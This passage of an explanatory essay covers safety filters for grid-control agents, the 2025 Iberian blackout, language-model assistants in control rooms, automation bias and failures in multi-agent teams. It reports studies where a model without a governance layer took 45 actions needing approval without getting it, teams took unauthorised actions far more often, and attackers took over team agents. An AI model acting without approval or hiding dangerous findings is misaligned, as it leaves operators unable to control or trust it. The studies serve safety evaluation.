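The first part is the sum of the squared changes to the actions. The function fᵢ predicts the voltage at bus i from the agents' observations, o, and the corrected actions. If the proposed actions are already safe, the filter leaves them unchanged. Mylonas and colleagues chose a linear fᵢ, which lets a computer reliably find the best solution.

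If the filter's assumptions hold, the voltages stay within the limits whatever the agents propose, so nobody has to show that the learned part is safe. The clinic's prescription gate has the same advantage, but the filter needs much more information than the gate, which only has to look up a drug code.

The filter needs an accurate grid model because it limits predicted voltages, not actual ones. The model that Mylonas and colleagues trained had an average error of 0.00138, but a guarantee depends on the largest error. If the prediction can be wrong by up to 0.005, the filter has to keep predicted voltages between 0.955 and 1.045. The model also becomes outdated when the grid company switches a line or a street gets ten new car chargers. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes a filter that generally kept errors acceptable but still violated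 a voltage limit by as much as 0.0104. The review concludes that such filters give no hard guarantee without a fallback.

The filter also needs current measurements. If a cloud clears between the reading and the action, the correction will be based on outdated conditions. The filter must also receive every agent's proposed action and send back corrections before the devices act, which reintroduces the central computer and communication links that local control was supposed to avoid. The filter of Mylonas and colleagues works without help from the grid company, but it still combines the actions of all the agents.

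Finally, a filter can keep the system safe only if a safe action exists. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. This is stricter than checking only the next step. A filter that checks only one step ahead might let every battery on a street charge fully by 11 a.m., since the voltage is fine at that moment. At noon, no battery could absorb the solar output, and the filter may have to switch off panels.

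A simpler kind of filter blocks an unsafe action instead of looking for the nearest safe one. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), the filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with no action if it would overload a line. This works only if doing nothing is safe, and in a solar neighbourhood, voltages can exceed the limit even when no agent acts.

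The nearest safe solution may be unfair. For a single voltage limit, the filter reduces each device's action in proportion to that device's effect on the voltage. Houses at the end of a line usually affect the voltage there more than houses near the substation do, so they would lose more of their solar income.

### Two inverters on one bus

Suppose the voltage at a bus is 1.00 and two inverters each plan an action that would raise it by 0.03. Each inverter predicts a voltage of 1.03, finds that this is within the limit, and goes ahead. Together they raise the voltage to 1.06. Each check was correct for the inverter's own action but didn't account for the other inverter's.

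The problem can persist even if the inverters measure the result. If both read 1.06 and cancel their actions, the bus voltage returns to 1.00, each inverter again detects room to act, and the cycle can repeat.

A filter that sees both plans would reduce each action to 0.025, for a total of 1.05. The inverters can get the same result without communicating if each has a fixed budget of 0.025 that it never exceeds. Such budgets are a simple form of contract between components. They have a cost when the inverters' needs differ:

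| What the inverters plan | Separate checks | Joint filter | Budgets of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 and 0.03 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.04 and 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.025 |

In the second row, the first house's full export would be safe, but the budget blocks more than a third of it. With 20 inverters on the bus, each would have a budget of only 0.0025, which would apply even if all the neighbours' panels were switched off.

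The budgets must also allow for the highest voltage the bus could reach before the inverters act. If other customers can push it to 1.02, the inverters have only 0.03 left to share, or 0.015 each. Any device connected outside the scheme uses up part of that margin unnoticed.

The grid company could change the budgets every hour to suit demand, but it has to confirm that one inverter's budget has been reduced before it increases the other's. Suppose it wants to move from 0.025 each to 0.04 for the first inverter and 0.01 for the second. If the first message arrives and the second is lost, the budgets add up to 0.065 instead of 0.05. Trading agents that share a limit similarly have to reserve capacity before they send an order.

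### Results in simulated networks

Wang and colleagues' benchmark is still in wide use. Its three networks have 33, 141 and 322 buses, with 6, 22 and 38 agents, according to *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). More recent studies have used networks of similar size:

| Study and network | Test | Learning agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
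| Pan and colleagues: 141 buses, 12 agents | Training limits, 0.94–1.06 | Violations in 0% of steps | Droop control 0%, no control 0% |
| The same | Tighter limits, 0.96–1.04 | 10.2% | Droop control 12.4%, no control 18.2% |
| The same | Heavier demand | 0.5% | Droop control 0.7%, no control 1.9% |
| Huang and colleagues: 33 buses, 4 charging stations | Limits of 0.95–1.05 | Average violation of 0.0042 | Other learning methods 0.0061–0.0093 |
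| Mylonas and colleagues: 33 buses, 5 buildings | One week, with a safety filter | No violations | 1 and 3 violations without a filter |

The first row shows that a record without violations can mean little. The agents of Pan and colleagues controlled batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads for 150 simulated days without a violation, but a network with no control had none either. The highest voltage never exceeded 1.000, even when the researchers doubled the solar capacity, so the test did not include the midday problem that the agents are supposed to solve.

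The agents behaved the same under the tighter limits because they had no information about the change. The 10.2% therefore measures how much margin their behaviour had left within the original limits. Doubling the penalty in training made almost no difference. The automatically adjusted penalty did worse than a fixed one, with violations in 16.5% of steps.

*Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with an automatically adjusted penalty. Each agent ran a charging station with ten chargers and saw only the voltages and loads at its own bus and its direct neighbours. The study reports about 45% less voltage violation than other learning methods, which is roughly the improvement over the average of the three. The improvement over the best of them was 31%. Some violations remained, and the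 study did not compare the agents with droop control.

Only the agents with the safety filter had no violations. They also came closer to the best possible earnings, at 12% below a solution calculated with perfect hindsight, compared with 15% and 16% for the agents without the filter. However, the test lasted only one week. Even if each of its 168 hours were an independent trial, the rule of three would only support a violation rate below 1.8%, and hours on the same sunny day are far from independent.

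None of these agents ran on a real grid. The studies used real records of demand, sunshine or car charging, but calculated the voltages in a simulator. Pan and colleagues warn that good results on their tasks do not guarantee safe operation in the real world. A simulated test is especially easy for a filter to pass if the same simulator also produced the data for the filter's grid model, as it did for Mylonas and colleagues. A real network would reveal errors that the simulator and the model share.

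### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Wang and colleagues chose voltage control as a first task for learning agents partly because it tolerates errors and its failures have relatively mild consequences. That is reasonable for a single street, but on the high-voltage transmission grid, excessive voltage can spread much further, as it did in the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

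The blackout is relevant here because the power plants had separate controllers that affected one another through the voltage. It involved ordinary plants, fixed control rules, protective relays and manual switching, and AI agents did not cause it. The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* quotes the board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, as finding no sign of a cyberattack.

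An official panel of 49 experts investigated. The slides for its factual report, the Expert Panel's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), and the briefing on its final report, Expert Panel (2026), give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
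| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

In the Iberian power outage, 22 seconds passed between the first disconnection and the loss of synchronism. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

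Each disconnection raised the voltage, which made the next more likely. Many plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and they stopped doing so when they disconnected. The transmission lines also carried less power, which raised their voltage further. Automatic defences that cut off customers could not stop the collapse because they address a shortage of power, not excess voltage.

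The panel found no single cause. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that produced 100 megawatts and absorbed 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 after halving its output, even if the voltage was already too high. Some conventional plants did not provide the reactive power the rules required. Staff had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

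The plants' own protection had too little margin. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, and Meyer-Tien reports that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440. The first transformer disconnected when the transmission side was at only 417.9 kilovolts, or 1.045 times nominal. The panel found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the system. A relay that disconnects a plant may protect that plant but raise the voltage for all the others.

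Homes probably contributed too. One inverter company reported that small units, such as household solar systems, had disconnected as the voltage rose. Disconnecting a unit that is exporting power usually lowers the voltage on its street. But when many units disconnect, the local networks draw more power from the transmission grid, and the expert panel found that this change in flows reduced the load on some transmission lines and raised their voltage. Safety filters that switch off their inverters as a fallback could have the same effect if many did so together. Their designers would have to test the fallback by simulating thousands of inverters at once, in a model that includes the transmission grid.

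The blackout is a good reason to use fast automatic voltage control, since no operator could have approved each correction in 22 seconds. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, recommended that all generators provide control that responds to the voltage. But ENTSO-E (2026) describes the remedies as technology already available, and a fixed droop rule can respond as quickly as a learned one. In Pan and colleagues' test, the agents reduced line losses by 2.8% compared with droop control and had somewhat fewer violations under stress. A grid company would have to weigh that gain against the cost of the filter, communication links and tests that the agents need.

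## Language-model agents in the grid control room

Automatic equipment makes the fastest corrections on a grid, and operators in a control room decide most of the others. They watch power flows and voltages across a region, schedule when equipment goes out of service for repairs, and respond when something fails. They can tell a power station to produce more or less, switch a line in or out, and, as a last resort, cut off customers.

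Much of this work is done to meet the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one component, such as a line, transformer or generator, without overloading another or pushing a voltage outside its limits. N is the number of components in service. A power-flow program checks this by removing each component in turn from a model of the grid and calculating the resulting flows and voltages. After a real failure, the operator has to make the grid secure against the next one. In North America, operators have at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of the limits that protect the wider network.

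### SAFEGUARD, 2001–2004

The idea of placing a layer of software agents between automatic equipment and the operator is more than twenty years old. CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes SAFEGUARD as such a layer, meant to protect electricity and telecom networks from widespread failures.

*Safeguarding Critical Infrastructures*, by Gamez, Nadjm-Tehrani and colleagues, describes the design, which did not involve language models. Some agents collected alarms from existing security software, and others learned a network's normal behaviour and looked for departures from it. Correlation agents combined these reports into a diagnosis, and action agents responded. An interface agent showed the operator a ranked list of alarms and asked for permission where necessary.

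The electricity agents used physics to catch false readings. The power entering a bus must equal the power leaving it, and a line with an open switch should carry none. If the readings broke such a rule, a sensor had probably failed or someone had tampered with the data.

An agent could act alone only when delay seemed riskier than acting on limited information, for example against a computer worm that spreads within ten minutes. It had to wait for the operator if the response was not urgent or could damage essential functions.

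The telecom tests used a network of about 50 computers, which produced more than two million alarms in two weeks, although there were very few attacks. The best method for combining alarms, a neural network, detected 95% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 78% and 5% for a simple sum of alarm severities. For the electricity tests, the developers sent simulated grid data through a real computer network.

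The system as a whole was still in testing shortly before the project ended in May 2004. Its developers hoped to turn it into a commercial product, but neither their account nor the EU's record contains any mention of a control room that adopted it.

### One overloaded line, from alarm to approval

In current designs, language-model agents assess the situation and propose an action, a power-flow program calculates its effects, and a human operator approves or rejects the action.

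Suppose a city imports power over three identical lines that share it equally, each with a limit of 100 megawatts. A storm disconnects one line, and demand then rises until the city needs to import 210 megawatts. Ignoring losses, each remaining line carries 105 megawatts, which triggers an alarm.

An agent gathers the alarm, the latest measurements and the operating procedure for these lines. It proposes that a gas plant in the city produce 20 megawatts more. The power-flow program simulates this on a copy of the grid model and finds that each line would carry 95 megawatts, so the alarm would clear. The program then runs the N-1 check, which shows that if either line failed, the other would have to carry all 190 megawatts.

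The agent therefore revises its proposal. The gas plant should produce 60 megawatts more, and a battery in the city should supply another 50.

| Situation | Imports (MW) | Each line carries | If one more line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines in service | 195 | 65 | 97.5 |
| One line lost, demand higher | 210 | 105 | 210 |
| First proposal | 190 | 95 | 190 |
| Second proposal | 100 | 50 | 100 |

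The operator sees the second proposal with the calculated flows, approves it and sends the instructions. A tool that ran only the first calculation would have shown the operator the 20-megawatt proposal as a solution, with the alarm marked as cleared.

### GridMind and Grid-Agent

Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) built GridMind, a system that lets engineers study a grid by conversation. One agent looks for the cheapest way to run the power stations within the grid's limits, and another performs the N-1 check. A conventional solver does the arithmetic. All six language models they tried solved the cost problem on a standard 118-bus test grid every time.

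The N-1 results were less consistent. Five models named the same five critical lines and put the worst overload at 137%. GPT-5 Mini gave a different list and a figure of 165%. Jin and colleagues suggest it may have found stress that the others missed. But a solver can calculate the worst overload by removing every line in turn, so the figure should not depend on which model calls the solver.

One sample report on the same grid lists no voltage or line violations, although generation is 373.6 megawatts short of demand, a gap of almost 9%. On a real grid, generation has to cover demand and losses. The agent mentioned the gap and recommended checking the data, but GridMind's design calls for an automatic recovery step when power does not balance. In the same report, the busiest line is at 3.97% of its limit. With limits that loose, "no violations" means very little, and the 3.97% figure is hard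 to reconcile with a 137% overload after a single outage.

In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), agents change a simulated grid. A planning agent proposes switching lines, using batteries or reducing demand. A second agent applies the plan to a copy of the grid, and a third reruns the power flow and reverses the changes if they did not help. The tests covered seven scenarios on three small grids, with up to 29 violations at once. Four of the six language models resolved every scenario, while the two smallest succeeded in 63% and 44% of cases. The fastest model took less than six seconds on average.

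The 100% success rate is based on only seven scenarios. If each counts as one independent trial, seven successes rule out only failure rates above about 35%. The agents could also add a battery at a bus of their choice, and most models used this option often. Engineers can add batteries when planning next year's network, but this option isn't available to an operator dealing with an overloaded line. Zhang and colleagues present the system as exploratory and have yet to compare it with standard optimisation software.

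The repeated check seems necessary. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which alternates between repairs and power-flow calculations. A language model that had to repair the grid in a single attempt fully succeeded in 0–23% of cases, depending on the test set.

### Harder tests in 2026

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find dangerous pairs of failures, which the N-1 rule does not cover. The 39-bus test grid has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst.

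| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: try the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

One of the agents' tools gave them the fixed rule's ranking, and they could have matched the rule's score by following it. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit its report. Mistral-Nemo used only 28 of its 80 simulations on average. No language model tried to reduce the danger, although they all had a tool to do so.

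The benchmark penalises "false-safe" conclusions, in which an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without a supporting calculation. Leaving a dangerous pair of lines off the list also counts, and an operator who reads the list has no way to notice the omission. On a grid this small, a computer could check all 1,035 pairs. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs, so it matters more which ones the agent chooses to simulate. Models released since GPT-5.5 may choose better.

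Three of the same researchers, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, also built an assistant for control rooms. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes how they connected a language model to a 35-bus model of the Greek transmission grid that uses real measurements. The language model can only choose analysis tools from an approved list. A layer of fixed code limits the number of steps, holds back any action with outside effects until someone approves it, and copies every number in the answer from the calculated results.

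The assistant attempted 118 tasks five times each. It completed 93.7% of the 590 runs successfully and didn't break the layer's rules in any of them. In a separate test without the layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that required approval without getting it. By the rule of three, the 590 runs without a violation give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the violation rate. Because the runs repeat the same 118 tasks, a bound of about 2.5% is safer.

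In 11 of 310 analysis runs, the assistant chose the wrong data or settings, such as the neighbouring hour or a forecast of generation instead of demand, so its figures were real but not the ones requested. In 3 of 60 approval tasks, it proposed an action on one line when the request had named two. These 3 runs still complied with the approval rule, which requires only that someone approves the action, even if it is the wrong one. A test program acted as the operator, so the experiment could not measure whether a person would have noticed the error.

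### What control rooms use

The best-documented assistant at a grid operator helps staff review requests to take equipment out of service. California ISO, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, receives hundreds of these requests a day. Its staff check each one, because a wrong entry can distort later studies of the grid. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a pilot of Genie, an assistant from the software company OATI. Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, finds similar past cases and suggests next steps, but operators make the final decision.

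Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that operators began testing Genie's four agents separately in July 2025. One extracts key terms from requests, and another searches old records. OATI hoped to integrate the agents into California ISO's outage software by December. In 2026, OATI joined California ISO and two research institutes on a conference panel. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three deployments discussed there as "moving from pilot to production".

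The pilot's first measure of success was whether operators spent less time reviewing requests. Operators could reduce that time by accepting every suggestion without reading it, so California ISO also needs to count the errors they miss.

Other organisations describe a similar supporting role. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from an American national laboratory, propose an assistant called eGridGPT that would combine a language model with simulations and help operators when 1,000 alarms arrive in an hour. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, recommends machine learning as decision support to help operators act faster in critical moments. NERC's binding standards require a certified person at the desk but set no accuracy requirement for a language model that advises that person.

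The evidence needed to trust an agent depends on whether it gives advice or controls equipment. If Genie finds the wrong document, an operator can open it and see that it is irrelevant. A proposal to switch a power line is harder to judge by reading, so it also needs a calculation. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) takes this approach to precautionary shutoffs during wildfire weather. A language model proposes which lines to open, and conventional grid software can check the plan. An agent that operates equipment itself would also need limits that work without human supervision. However, an advisory agent also effectively controls the grid if an operator approves every proposal.

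### What the calculation leaves out

Like a safety filter, a power-flow program can check a proposal only against its grid model and the data it receives. Suppose the gas plant in the city example has a faulty valve and can add only 30 megawatts instead of 60. Imports would then be 130 megawatts, and the loss of one more line would overload the last remaining line by 30%. If nobody has entered the fault in the model, the program will still pass the proposal.

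Another gap is that an ordinary power-flow calculation describes only a single moment. If the battery stores 50 megawatt-hours, it will be empty after an hour at 50 megawatts, and the city will again depend on lines that cannot withstand another failure. An agent can also request the calculation for the wrong hour, as the Greek assistant did in three runs. A correct result for 5 p.m. can be misleading if demand peaks at 6 p.m.

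Real blackouts have involved such gaps. Gamez and colleagues recount that a software fault left operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy with outdated information for more than an hour before the North American blackout of August 2003. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, the first transformer disconnected well below the grid's official voltage limit. A simulation that assumed every plant would stay connected up to that limit would have missed the first step of the collapse.

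SAFEGUARD's consistency checks can detect a meter that disagrees with its neighbours, but not a faulty valve or an incorrect protection setting. For those, the operator's knowledge is the remaining safeguard, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process. That safeguard works only if the operator has time to think about the proposal.

### Approval by habit

At 1,000 alarms an hour, a new one arrives every 3.6 seconds. An operator facing that rate has good reasons to accept a proposal that comes with a clean calculation. Automation bias can make approval a habit, as it can for Utah's reviewing physicians.

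None of the grid studies above measured how often operators catch wrong advice, so the evidence has to come from other industries. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simplified flight task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for those whose aid failed to announce the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

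Professionals are also vulnerable to automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 45%.

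These rates may not carry over to a control room. Grid operators can run another calculation or call a colleague, while the radiologists had to judge an ambiguous image. But operators may also have to work while alarms are sounding, which the radiologists did not.

If operators become less attentive as an assistant becomes more accurate, the number of errors they miss falls by less than the assistant's error rate. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 proposals, 5% of them wrong, and operators catch 80% of the wrong ones, so ten get through. A better assistant is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but operators now see errors so rarely that they catch just 20%, and four get through. Uncaught errors fall by a factor of 2.5, even though the assistant makes a tenth as many.

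Al-Refai and colleagues found inadequate human oversight in every engineering field they surveyed, including power systems. They also found a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness and little use of formal verification or run-time monitoring. The studies of grid agents have the same problems. They used different grids and definitions of success, and none included a human operator. The developers of the Greek assistant plan a control-room simulation that will compare operators with and without the assistant and record whether they notice answers based on the wrong data.

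Grid companies could run a similar test themselves, because operators already train on simulators. Airports already test screeners this way, by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans and measuring how many the screeners find. A grid company could mix 30 wrong proposals into several weeks of simulator sessions. If operators rejected all 30, the rule of three would put their miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. Their miss rate on a real night shift would probably be higher, because people in training expect to be tested. If they missed ten of the 30, the company would know that operator approval adds much less protection than its procedures rely on.

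## Agents that pass tests alone and fail together

A team of agents can fail even when each agent has passed its own tests. The two inverters that together pushed a bus over its voltage limit failed this way, and agents that work in ordinary language can too. Suppose a hospital agent reads a patient's record and correctly reports that it lists no allergies. A second agent shortens this to "no allergies", and a third recommends penicillin. The patient is allergic to penicillin, but her record doesn't list it because nobody asked her. All three agents might well have passed their own tests, because an empty allergy field usually means no allergies, and penicillin is a reasonable choice for a patient who has none.

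### Fourteen kinds of failure

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents as designers, programmers and testers. Others solve maths problems, repair code or operate everyday apps.

To build their classification, called MAST, the researchers first read about 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines of text each. They noted every problem without starting from a list of categories, then turned the notes into definitions and tested whether three people applied them in the same way. Agreement was at first only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers rewrote, merged and split the definitions. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled most of the runs,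 and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a finished step, disobeying the task's requirements, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for missing information, drifting off the task, acting against one's own reasoning |
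| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or wrongly |

In an earlier count from about 200 runs, repeated steps made up 17% of failures, actions that contradicted the agent's own reasoning 14%, and failures to ask for clarification 12%. Ignoring another agent's input made up only 0.2%. Agents that rarely ignore one another will probably also act on one another's mistakes.

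Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a new arrangement of the agents raised it by 15.6. It still failed on more than half of its tasks. The researchers expect that better models alone will not solve the problem. They compare agent teams to human organisations, where capable people can fail because the organisation is badly designed.

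The comparison is plausible, but the data only partly support it. The runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which newer models have since surpassed. An agent working alone can also repeat a step or stop too early. More than a third of the failures that the earlier count classed as misalignment between agents were actions that contradicted the agent's own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone.

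### Which failures belong to the team

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). To find out whether a failure comes from the team, they proposed asking what happens when testers remove the connection between the agents. If the failure remains unchanged, it comes from the individual agents. If it becomes rarer or less harmful, the connection amplified it. If it disappears, connecting the agents created it. Some failures, such as collusion, exist only between agents, so testers have to study them with the connection in place.

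Suppose a bank gives 1,000 payment tasks to a single agent that has all the necessary tools, and it fails on 20. A team of five agents fails on 60 of the same tasks, but on only 35 when the bank clears the team's shared memory between tasks. Shared memory then accounts for about 25 of the 60 failures and the rest of the team's design for about 15, while about 20 would probably have happened with a single agent too. Real comparisons rarely separate the causes this clearly because, as Yang and colleagues point out, changing one part of a design often alters several others, such as who can see a message and who may act on it. They examined 44 works on evaluation and benchmarks and concluded that isolating the effect of interaction is still an open problem.

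Unlike MAST, the *MasDrift* study of delegated authority compared teams of agents with single agents on the same tasks, using models from 2026. Teams with three levels of supervisors took unauthorised actions about 50 times as often as single agents, so a company that had tested only the single agent would have badly underestimated the problem.

Other recent studies describe how such failures develop. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had teams of agents estimate probabilities for forecasting questions. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents late in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent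 LLM Systems* (2026) classified the causes of failure in multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, allowing several labels per discussion because the causes often interact. It left out discussions that ended correctly, so it cannot show how often the same habits do no harm.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary software tests miss these problems. Such tests rely on five assumptions: a program repeats its behaviour, evidence about its parts supports a claim about the whole, its requirements can be written as exact inputs and outputs, testers can imitate the working environment, and a result obtained before launch stays valid. All five are weak for agents. The assumption about parts and the whole matters most here, because failures often arise from how planning, memory, tools, users and other agents are connected.

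Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers on testing agents. Of these, 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 were mainly about whether a result stays valid over time. The work on multi-agent systems consisted mostly of benchmarks. The counts don't measure the quality of the studies, and a single reviewer chose the papers from 4,767 records. Even so, a hospital that wants to know whether last year's test of its agents working together is still valid will find little research to rely on.

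### How an error spreads

The simplest way for agents to fail together is through a message. In the penicillin example, the first agent's report was accurate, but the second agent left out that the record merely listed no allergies. The third agent could not restore that detail because it saw only the summary. Yang and colleagues describe how a message's origin, purpose and permissions can disappear when agents translate, summarise or delegate, even if each exchange looks valid. They also cite research in which a group reached a false conclusion from reports that were each true, so a checker that examines one message at a time could miss the problem.

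Testing agents on imperfect messages would help. A hospital could give the third agent summaries with typical omissions and count how often it asks for the original record. It could also require every summary to link to its source, or use a fixed form in which "none recorded" and "patient confirms none" are different entries.

Errors spread more slowly through shared memory, but they last longer there. Suppose an agent at a grid company stores a line's limit as 120 megawatts instead of 100, and four other agents use the figure to write maintenance plans. An engineer later replaces the faulty agent, but the wrong limit remains in the database. Correcting it doesn't fix the four plans, which may not contain the number 120. To find them, the company needs a record of which agent wrote each entry and what other agents derived from it. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery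 much less than spread, particularly where memories, documents or delegated permissions outlast the agent that caused the problem.

How far an error spreads depends on how many other agents each agent writes to. An error keeps spreading if each agent that accepts it misleads more than one other on average. Suppose agents accept a wrong message 30% of the time. If each agent writes to two others, each mistaken agent misleads 0.6 others on average, and the error dies out after reaching an average of about 1.5 more agents (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 and so on). With five recipients, each mistaken agent misleads 1.5 others, and the error spreads until few agents are left to mislead.

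That calculation leaves out corrections, which travel along the same connections. In *MedSentry*, the medical team whose members all talked to one another resisted a harmful member better than teams with any other layout. Other research has found that harmful content spreads faster in fully connected networks. Both findings can be true, because extra connections help when the other agents recognise the error and do harm otherwise. A central coordinator involves a similar trade-off, since it sees enough to notice contradictions but its own errors reach every agent.

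### Trust scores

Researchers studied how software agents should handle unreliable partners long before language models existed. In an open market, agents with different owners had to decide which unfamiliar agents to deal with, and a common solution was a trust score, a number that summarises an agent's past behaviour.

The evidence for a score can come from direct experience, reputation or certified reputation. An agent gains direct experience by counting the results of its own dealings with a partner. This evidence is hard to fake, but the agent has none about a stranger. To learn a stranger's reputation, it asks other agents about their dealings with the stranger, which gives more evidence but depends on their honesty. In certified reputation, the stranger presents signed references from earlier partners. Nobody has to search for witnesses, but the stranger chooses which references to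 show. An agent with 60 satisfied partners and 40 dissatisfied ones could present ten authentic references that are all excellent.

Jøsang and Ismail proposed a simple way to turn such evidence into a number in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the score is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The formula assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The score is then the expected probability that the next outcome will be good, and a new agent starts at 1/2. An agent with 98 good outcomes and 2 bad ones has a score of 99/102, or about 0.97.

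An agent with 32 good outcomes and no bad ones has exactly the same score, 33/34. The score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, so anyone who uses it should also look at the counts. A score of 0.97 is fairly low for serious work, since it means expecting about one bad outcome in 34. To reach 0.999, an agent needs 998 good outcomes and no bad ones.

A long record also makes the score slow to change. The agent at 0.97 would fall below one half only after 97 bad outcomes in a row. Many systems therefore multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9, before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the counts never total more than 10, so even a perfect agent stays below 11/12, or about 0.92, and seven bad outcomes in a row bring it below one half. But seven good outcomes also halve the weight of an earlier serious error. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026)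 used a forgetting factor to score language-model agents that negotiate, and the scores likewise stayed between 1/12 and 11/12. The language models only counted good and bad events, and fixed code calculated the scores, so an agent could not improve its score through persuasion.

### What the score misses

| What happens | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with 98 good and 2 bad small payments steals one large payment | 0.97 | 0.96 |
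| An agent with 2 good and 8 bad outcomes receives 90 false good reports | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| An agent with 2 good and 8 bad outcomes returns under a new identity | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| An agent with 98 good and 2 bad outcomes gets a new model, which fails in 10 of its first 20 tasks | 0.97 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the formula gives every outcome equal weight. If the 100 small payments were worth $10 each and the large one $50,000, the single bad outcome cost 50 times the total value of the earlier payments. A bank could weight outcomes by their value or keep a separate score for large payments, but most agents would have little history of large payments. A hard limit on payment size works whatever the agent's record is.

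False reports are hard to filter out. Giving more weight to reporters with good reputations is circular because those reputations also come from reports, so a group of agents that praise one another can all look reliable. A receipt for each transaction proves that a deal took place, but the parties can still misdescribe how it went.

Any agent whose score is below the starting value has an incentive to take a new identity. Lowering the starting value removes that incentive but shuts out honest newcomers. Tying each identity to a registered company works better, and the registries that payment developers propose could support this if registration is costly enough.

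A model update has the opposite problem, because the identity stays the same while the behaviour changes. If the new model in the last row started with a fresh record, its score after 20 tasks would be 11/22, or 0.5, instead of 0.89. But erasing the record after every update would let a supplier remove a bad history by making a trivial change. The system could instead keep both records and give the new version only low-risk work until it has a history of its own.

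All these scores also depend on someone being able to tell a good outcome from a bad one soon after the agent acts. An agent that renews a prescription may get credit that day, even if the patient is harmed six weeks later.

### Scores in teams of language models

Recent work uses scores to find team members that an attacker has taken over or replaced. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) trains a small language model to rate each message in a discussion for accuracy and quality. The model learned from more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad replies from simulated attacks. After each round, every protected agent ranks the other agents by these ratings and ignores the lowest-ranked ones from then on.

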